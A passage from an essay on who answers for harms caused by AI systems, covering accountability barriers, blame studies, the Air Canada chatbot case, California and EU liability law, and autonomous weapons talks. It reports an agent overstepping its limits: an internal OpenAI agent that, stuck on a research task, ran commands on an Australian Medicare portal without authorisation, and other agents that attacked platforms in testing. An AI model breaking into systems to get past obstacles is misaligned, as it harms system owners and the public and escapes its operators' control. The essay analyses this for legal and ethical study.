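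Wiener's castaways, who draw lots, are in a similar position. He would probably have seen Danaher's proposal as the same wish to escape responsibility that he condemned. That would be too harsh, because the doctor has no right answer to avoid, and sparing her the guilt may harm nobody. But the program spares only the doctor, since somebody at the hospital must still decide whether it should take a patient's age into account.

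### Why nobody steps forward

Someone who deserves blame may still not come forward to answer for what happened. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that computers had created or strengthened. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains these barriers and applies them to machine learning.

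The barrier of "many hands" arises because no single person makes a large system. Companies spread decisions among many people, different groups write different parts of a program, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds more people, such as those who choose the data, define the task and decide which trained model is best. When a company takes a model that another company trained for general purposes and uses it for something narrow, it is hard to say whether the company that trained the model should have set clearer limits or the company using it should have checked it.

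Wiener saw part of this in his firing squad example and his reference to Eichmann, but the people in those examples know what the group is doing. He missed the case in which everyone does a small job tolerably well and the harm comes from how the jobs fit together. His usual example of a maker was Samuel, a single programmer.

The second barrier is the excuse that "bugs" are inevitable. Nissenbaum complained that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". This excuse is more plausible with machine learning, because a trained model always makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its developers can present every missed tumour as one of the errors they expected, even though people decided that 94% was good enough. Wiener said little about this excuse; the machines he feared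 most work perfectly but pursue the wrong goal.

Wiener saw the third barrier, the computer as scapegoat, more clearly than any other, since the machine's "presumed objectivity" was central to his account of how people evade responsibility. Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Cooper and colleagues add newer forms of scapegoating. Developers can blame chance, because the order of a model's training examples can change how well it detects tumours. They can also point to a mathematical guarantee that the system has met. Manufacturers can blame the human user, as has happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot.

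Nissenbaum called the last barrier "ownership without liability". Software companies insist on their property rights but disclaim responsibility for harm in the terms that customers click to accept. They may also refuse to let independent auditors examine a system by calling it a trade secret. Wiener's only similar example is the firm in "The Monkey's Paw". In 1964 few people had bought software as a separate product, so he had no such terms to criticize.

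### Whom do people blame?

Blaming a machine is useful as an excuse only if other people accept it. Psychologists have begun to test whether they do.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged scenarios in which an AI system had either low or medium agency (the capacity to act on its own). They blamed the human more when the AI had low agency and the AI more when it had medium agency. The AI's average blame rating rose from about 49 with low agency to about 68 with medium agency, and participants also saw it as more of a cause and better able to foresee the harm. The experiment supports Wiener's suspicion that an autonomous machine attracts blame, but it doesn't show that makers in particular escape it, because people can blame a machine more without blaming its developer less.

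*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) summarises several earlier experiments on this point, which gave conflicting results. In one, using stories based on publicised failures of AI, a moral violation made people see more wrong in the AI, but not in the organisation, programmers or users behind it. In another, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot to roughly similar degrees. One study found that people blamed an automated driver less when it and a human driver had both made mistakes, whereas Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation they tested. Respondents in a further study held both developers and users responsible for harm a machine had caused, and expected developers to pay more.

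People therefore seem quite ready to blame machines, but some of them still want the maker to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* can separate these reactions because it compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some to the AI with how they divide it when they cannot. If a juror assigns 40% of the fault to the AI, those 40 points might go to the developer once the AI is no longer an option, which would mean that blaming the AI had reduced the developer's share. They might instead go to the user or the victim, in which case removing the AI would not make the developer more accountable.

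This bears on how well Wiener's evasive official could expect his excuse to work, but it doesn't show who deserves blame, since people may be wrong about that.

### Did Wiener found computer ethics?

The philosopher Terrell Bynum has long argued that Wiener founded computer ethics in *Cybernetics* and *The Human Use of Human Beings*. Wiener was certainly early, since by 1954 he had raised Matthias's problem and given the opposite answer. He also wrote about unemployment, weapons and artificial limbs, which later became standard topics in the field.

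It is much harder to show that later writers learned these things from him. Matthias does not cite Wiener, and neither do Nissenbaum's 1996 article, Johnson's reply to Matthias or Tigard's paper denying the gap. The philosopher Walter Maner introduced the term "computer ethics" in the 1970s, more than a decade after the book. Bynum himself accepts that people largely ignored Wiener's work on ethics for decades.

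A writer who doesn't cite Wiener may still have been influenced by him through teachers or other books. Nissenbaum cites a 1972 article by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* quotes Wiener's warning that criticism of a machine may come too late. But Matthias, Nissenbaum and Johnson started from other people's work. Matthias took his idea of control from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, Nissenbaum took her account of blame from Joel Feinberg, and Johnson took her concept of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens.

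Bynum is right if a founder is the first person to work seriously on a field's problems, but wrong if a founder is someone whose work the field then built on. Wiener's influence is easier to document in AI safety research. Russell quotes him there, but on the purposes people give to machines, not on who is responsible for the results.

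## How does the law treat a maker who blames the machine?

A judge cannot leave a responsibility gap open as a philosopher can, because if the defendant doesn't pay for the harm, the victim bears the loss. Judges and legislators have lately refused to let companies blame the machine. But they have left most other defences in place, and some of those can have nearly the same effect.

Under a fault rule, someone pays for harm only if he caused it on purpose or by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, he pays for harm he caused even if he was careful. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays if a defect in its product hurt someone. In Europe, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

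These rules roughly match the distinction between causing, foreseeing and intending, which Wiener and Samuel blurred. Strict liability depends mainly on what the maker caused, liability for fault on what he should have foreseen, and guilt for most serious crimes on what he intended or knew.

Legal liability is also different from moral blame. A baker may have to pay a customer who bites on glass that came in a trusted supplier's flour, although nobody thinks worse of him. A developer whose reckless experiment happens to harm nobody deserves blame but usually owes no money.

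### The airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It said Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not accept applications after the trip, and the chatbot's answer linked to another page of the website that explained this. According to Business Law Today, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused a refund. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

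The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small claims, ruled for Moffatt in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* on 14 February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

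Air Canada's argument would have failed even if the chatbot had been a person, because employers are normally liable for the wrongs their employees do at work.

The tribunal based its decision on fault, finding that Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care and had not taken enough care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* adds that the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

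Air Canada deployed the chatbot, and the tribunal apparently heard no evidence about who had designed or programmed it. The decision therefore doesn't settle what the maker might owe Moffatt or the airline, and it doesn't bind other courts. The case was also easy, because the airline knew its own fare rules and could have tested the chatbot on them. Reasonable care is harder to define when a machine does something that nobody thought to test for.

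American lawyers had taken a similar view of programs 18 years earlier. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the American Law Institute's summary of the law on people who act for others. A comment on section 1.04 states that a program cannot be an agent in this sense, and that programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected, the user's legal position is the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned. The rabbis reached much the same result for a courtyard by asking whether it had duties or a choice, while the institute relied on its definition of a person.

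American judges often follow Restatements, although they are not statutes. The words "at present" allow for the answer to change later. The comment addresses the user's position and doesn't cover what a designer owes to the people his program harms.

### California removes one excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to the state's Civil Code that took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The definition of AI, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers machines that infer from their input how to produce outputs, whatever their level of autonomy, and would arguably include Samuel's checkers program.

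The law firm Baker Botts calls California's prohibition "narrow but targeted" and traces the idea to a 1979 IBM training slide stating that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. California lets machines make decisions but requires people to answer for them, which is closer to what Wiener wrote in 1954.

The new section does not make anyone strictly liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill started from the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of ordinary care. That rule remains, so a plaintiff who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of any other person or entity.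 Trade unions supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet opposed it.

A developer can therefore still use a form of Matthias's argument. He can no longer plead that the agent did it, but he can plead that no reasonable developer could have foreseen what it would do. The statute contains no test for telling these two pleas apart, so judges will have to work one out.

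In the invented case of the purchasing agent that deleted a supplier's orders, the developer, the software company and the retailer could still blame one another. The supplier would have a strong case against the developer if her lawyers found test results showing how often the agent used access nobody had given it. If the developer had never run the tests, the supplier would have to persuade the court that a careful developer would have run them.

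### A product that keeps learning

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) goes further, because victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

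The maker of Matthias's learning elevator defended himself by pointing out that it had changed its own settings since delivery. The directive largely takes away that defence. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. According to a recital explaining the reasons for the directive's rules, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that he still controls.

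This is very close to Wiener's view that a maker's surprise is no excuse.

The victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If Matthias's battery-saving robot dog gallops into a child, the parents are unlikely to know how it learned to gallop. If they present a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court will also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the parents show that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

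The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes, and damage to data, unless the data is used for professional purposes at all. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither the executive who lost money by missing a meeting because of the elevator nor a traveller in Moffatt's position would get anything under it.

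A manufacturer can also plead that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what anyone could have known, so his own ignorance is no defence. The outcome may depend on how narrowly the court describes the defect. Perhaps nobody could have discovered that this dog would gallop into this child, but engineers have long known that machines rewarded for saving power will find odd ways of moving. Member states can exclude this defence under certain conditions.

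In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a company was proven careless, the directive would in some cases have let courts presume that the carelessness caused what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who misses out on a job because of a faulty hiring program must therefore rely mainly on other laws, many of them national, and may have to show how the company's mistake led to the program's decision.

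### Who answers for a weapon?

Governments have adopted a principle close to Wiener's for weapons, the machines he feared most, but it isn't binding. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, adopted 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons. According to one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This applies throughout a weapon's life, so it covers designers too, but it doesn't settle whether a designer, a commander or a soldier is accountable for a particular attack.

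National law may protect the designer. A US Marine helicopter crashed into the sea, its co-pilot drowned, and his father sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. A contractor who cannot predict what a learning weapon will do may have little to warn about. But a court might doubt that specifications were reasonably precise if they left the weapon's behaviour to training.

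In November 2026 the treaty's parties met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that more than 100 states had been pushing for a new law, and that seven, including Austria and Brazil, wanted to negotiate a treaty within a year. The attempt failed on 21 November, after an all-night session, because Russia objected and all 128 parties have to agree. The conference asked states only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

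JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate to American as well as Russian opposition. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, the international lawyer Ziegler (2026) calls the result a "minimal consensus". Governments have agreed to start drafting without deciding whether the rules will bind them, and any one of them can still block the text. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most states favoured a binding agreement, but countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

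### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia in June 2026 shows how these rules apply when an agent does something its maker did not want. OpenAI had both made and deployed the agent, so it could not blame a customer.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of messages released in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

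| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
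| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator hear of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

Nobody in Australia received a warning for 83 days, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of them. The government then added a delay of more than a week. PM&C's official inquiry, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, so they did not suit this kind of incident.

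OpenAI did not blame the agent. Its spokesperson said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). The company apologised, and The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that it would set up an Australian task force to prevent further attacks. The phrase "a rogue AI agent", which makes the agent sound like the culprit, came from the government. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked several other platforms during testing, an expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) had warned that "The AI went rogue" must not become a way to shift responsibility away from the institutions behind such systems.

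The company's statement was presumably true. In Samuel's terms, the company had given the agent no intention of breaking into anything. But Dana McKay, a computing researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Information Age that it was a little disingenuous to call such models "misaligned", because their makers program them to overcome obstacles. If she is right, OpenAI could have expected this kind of behaviour, even if it did not expect the agent to target this particular portal.

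Albanese said in September that there would "obviously be legal consequences", but so far nobody has been prosecuted. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays the Guardian's report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties. The lawyer Blaine Hattie, who did not say whether anyone had committed an offence, told Information Age why prosecution would be difficult. One relevant crime is unauthorised access to restricted data. An agent is not a legal person and cannot have the required intent or knowledge, so prosecutors would have to prove that the company or someone in it had it. That is very difficult when the agent does something nobody ordered or foresaw. This responsibility gap arises in criminal law because intention matters more there than in most claims for money.

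A civil claim would face different problems. In a California court, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying the agent had acted autonomously, but Australia would have to show carelessness by OpenAI and a loss of its own. The cost of investigating and repairing the portal might count as a loss, though it would probably be small compared with the worry the breach caused. The EU directive would not help in a similar European case, because only individuals can claim under it and nobody was injured.

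The government has therefore proposed changing the criminal law. Its inquiry recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a model which engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would no longer need to prove that the company wanted the harm or knew about it. Australia already has such an offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Wiener made much the same point about people who open a bottle with a genie in it.

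The proposed offence is still based on fault, so a court would have to decide which steps were reasonable. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that OpenAI could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That seems too simple for an agent whose task was to find data online, but the company could have restricted the sites the agent visited or monitored what it sent them. Leaving out the usual safeguards would count against OpenAI unless it had a good reason and had put something else in their place.

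None of this is law yet. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It also plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that fail to report incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Albanese gave no direct answer when journalists asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed rules.

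### Should careful makers pay too?

Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what a careful maker would have done. Makers know far more than victims about how their systems behave and what it would cost to make them safer, so a victim may be unable to prove that a maker was careless even when it was.

The choice of liability rule affects which precautions makers take. Suppose an agent harms an outsider in one task out of 10,000, and each case costs the victim $2,000, for an average harm of 20 cents a task. A monitoring program that costs 5 cents a task would cut the average harm to 5 cents, so it is worth having. Under a fault rule, the maker will install it if he expects courts to find out that careful makers use it. If only his own engineers know that the monitoring is possible, he can leave it out and let the victims bear all 20 cents. Under strict liability, he would save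 15 cents a task in damages by spending 5 on monitoring, whatever the court knew.

Fault rules and strict liability can lead to different results even when every maker is careful. Suppose the agent's work is worth 8 cents a task after all other costs. Under a fault rule, a careful maker pays 5 cents for monitoring and keeps 3, while outsiders still suffer 5 cents of harm. Together, the maker and the outsiders are 2 cents worse off than if the agent had not run. Under strict liability, the maker would also have to pay for that harm, so he would stop running the agent.

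This argument is weaker for machines that mostly benefit people who cannot pay for them. The maker of Matthias's program for finding lung cancer in places without a pathologist might earn very little from each patient. If he had to pay for every tumour the program missed, he might withdraw it, although patients would be worse off without it. A legislator could limit strict liability to machines such as agents that act on other people's computers, or have the public share the cost of medical errors.

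Opponents also argue that heavy liability discourages investment. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the Australian government as trying to balance punishing poor safety against keeping AI companies interested in the country. The objection has some force, but a company may not be worth attracting if it invests only because others pay for its accidents.

Makers should not always be the ones who pay. A retailer that lets an agent read old emails full of passwords may be able to prevent more harm than the agent's developer can, and it has less reason to be careful if the developer always pays. EU law partly avoids this problem by reducing a victim's compensation when the victim was also at fault. But when a company's careless use of an agent harms someone else, the company pays only if the victim or the manufacturer brings a further claim against it.

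A more serious problem is that strict liability can discourage makers from looking for harm. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a company is liable for every harm it discovers, it may decide to search less thoroughly. The Australian inquiry recommended exploring legal protection for developers who promptly report incidents and near misses. Such protection would work best alongside heavier penalties for concealing them, so that a company that finds a breach is always better off reporting it.

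Strict liability would have done little about the Medicare breach, because compensation depends on the harm that occurred and Albanese called the direct implications minor. An award might not have produced an explanation either, just as the £200 in "The Monkey's Paw" did not. Walsh argued that AI companies are so wealthy that it is almost impossible to fine them enough, and wanted the people in charge to face criminal liability. If legislators want makers to take more care before a serious accident happens, they need penalties for running serious risks, even when no harm results.
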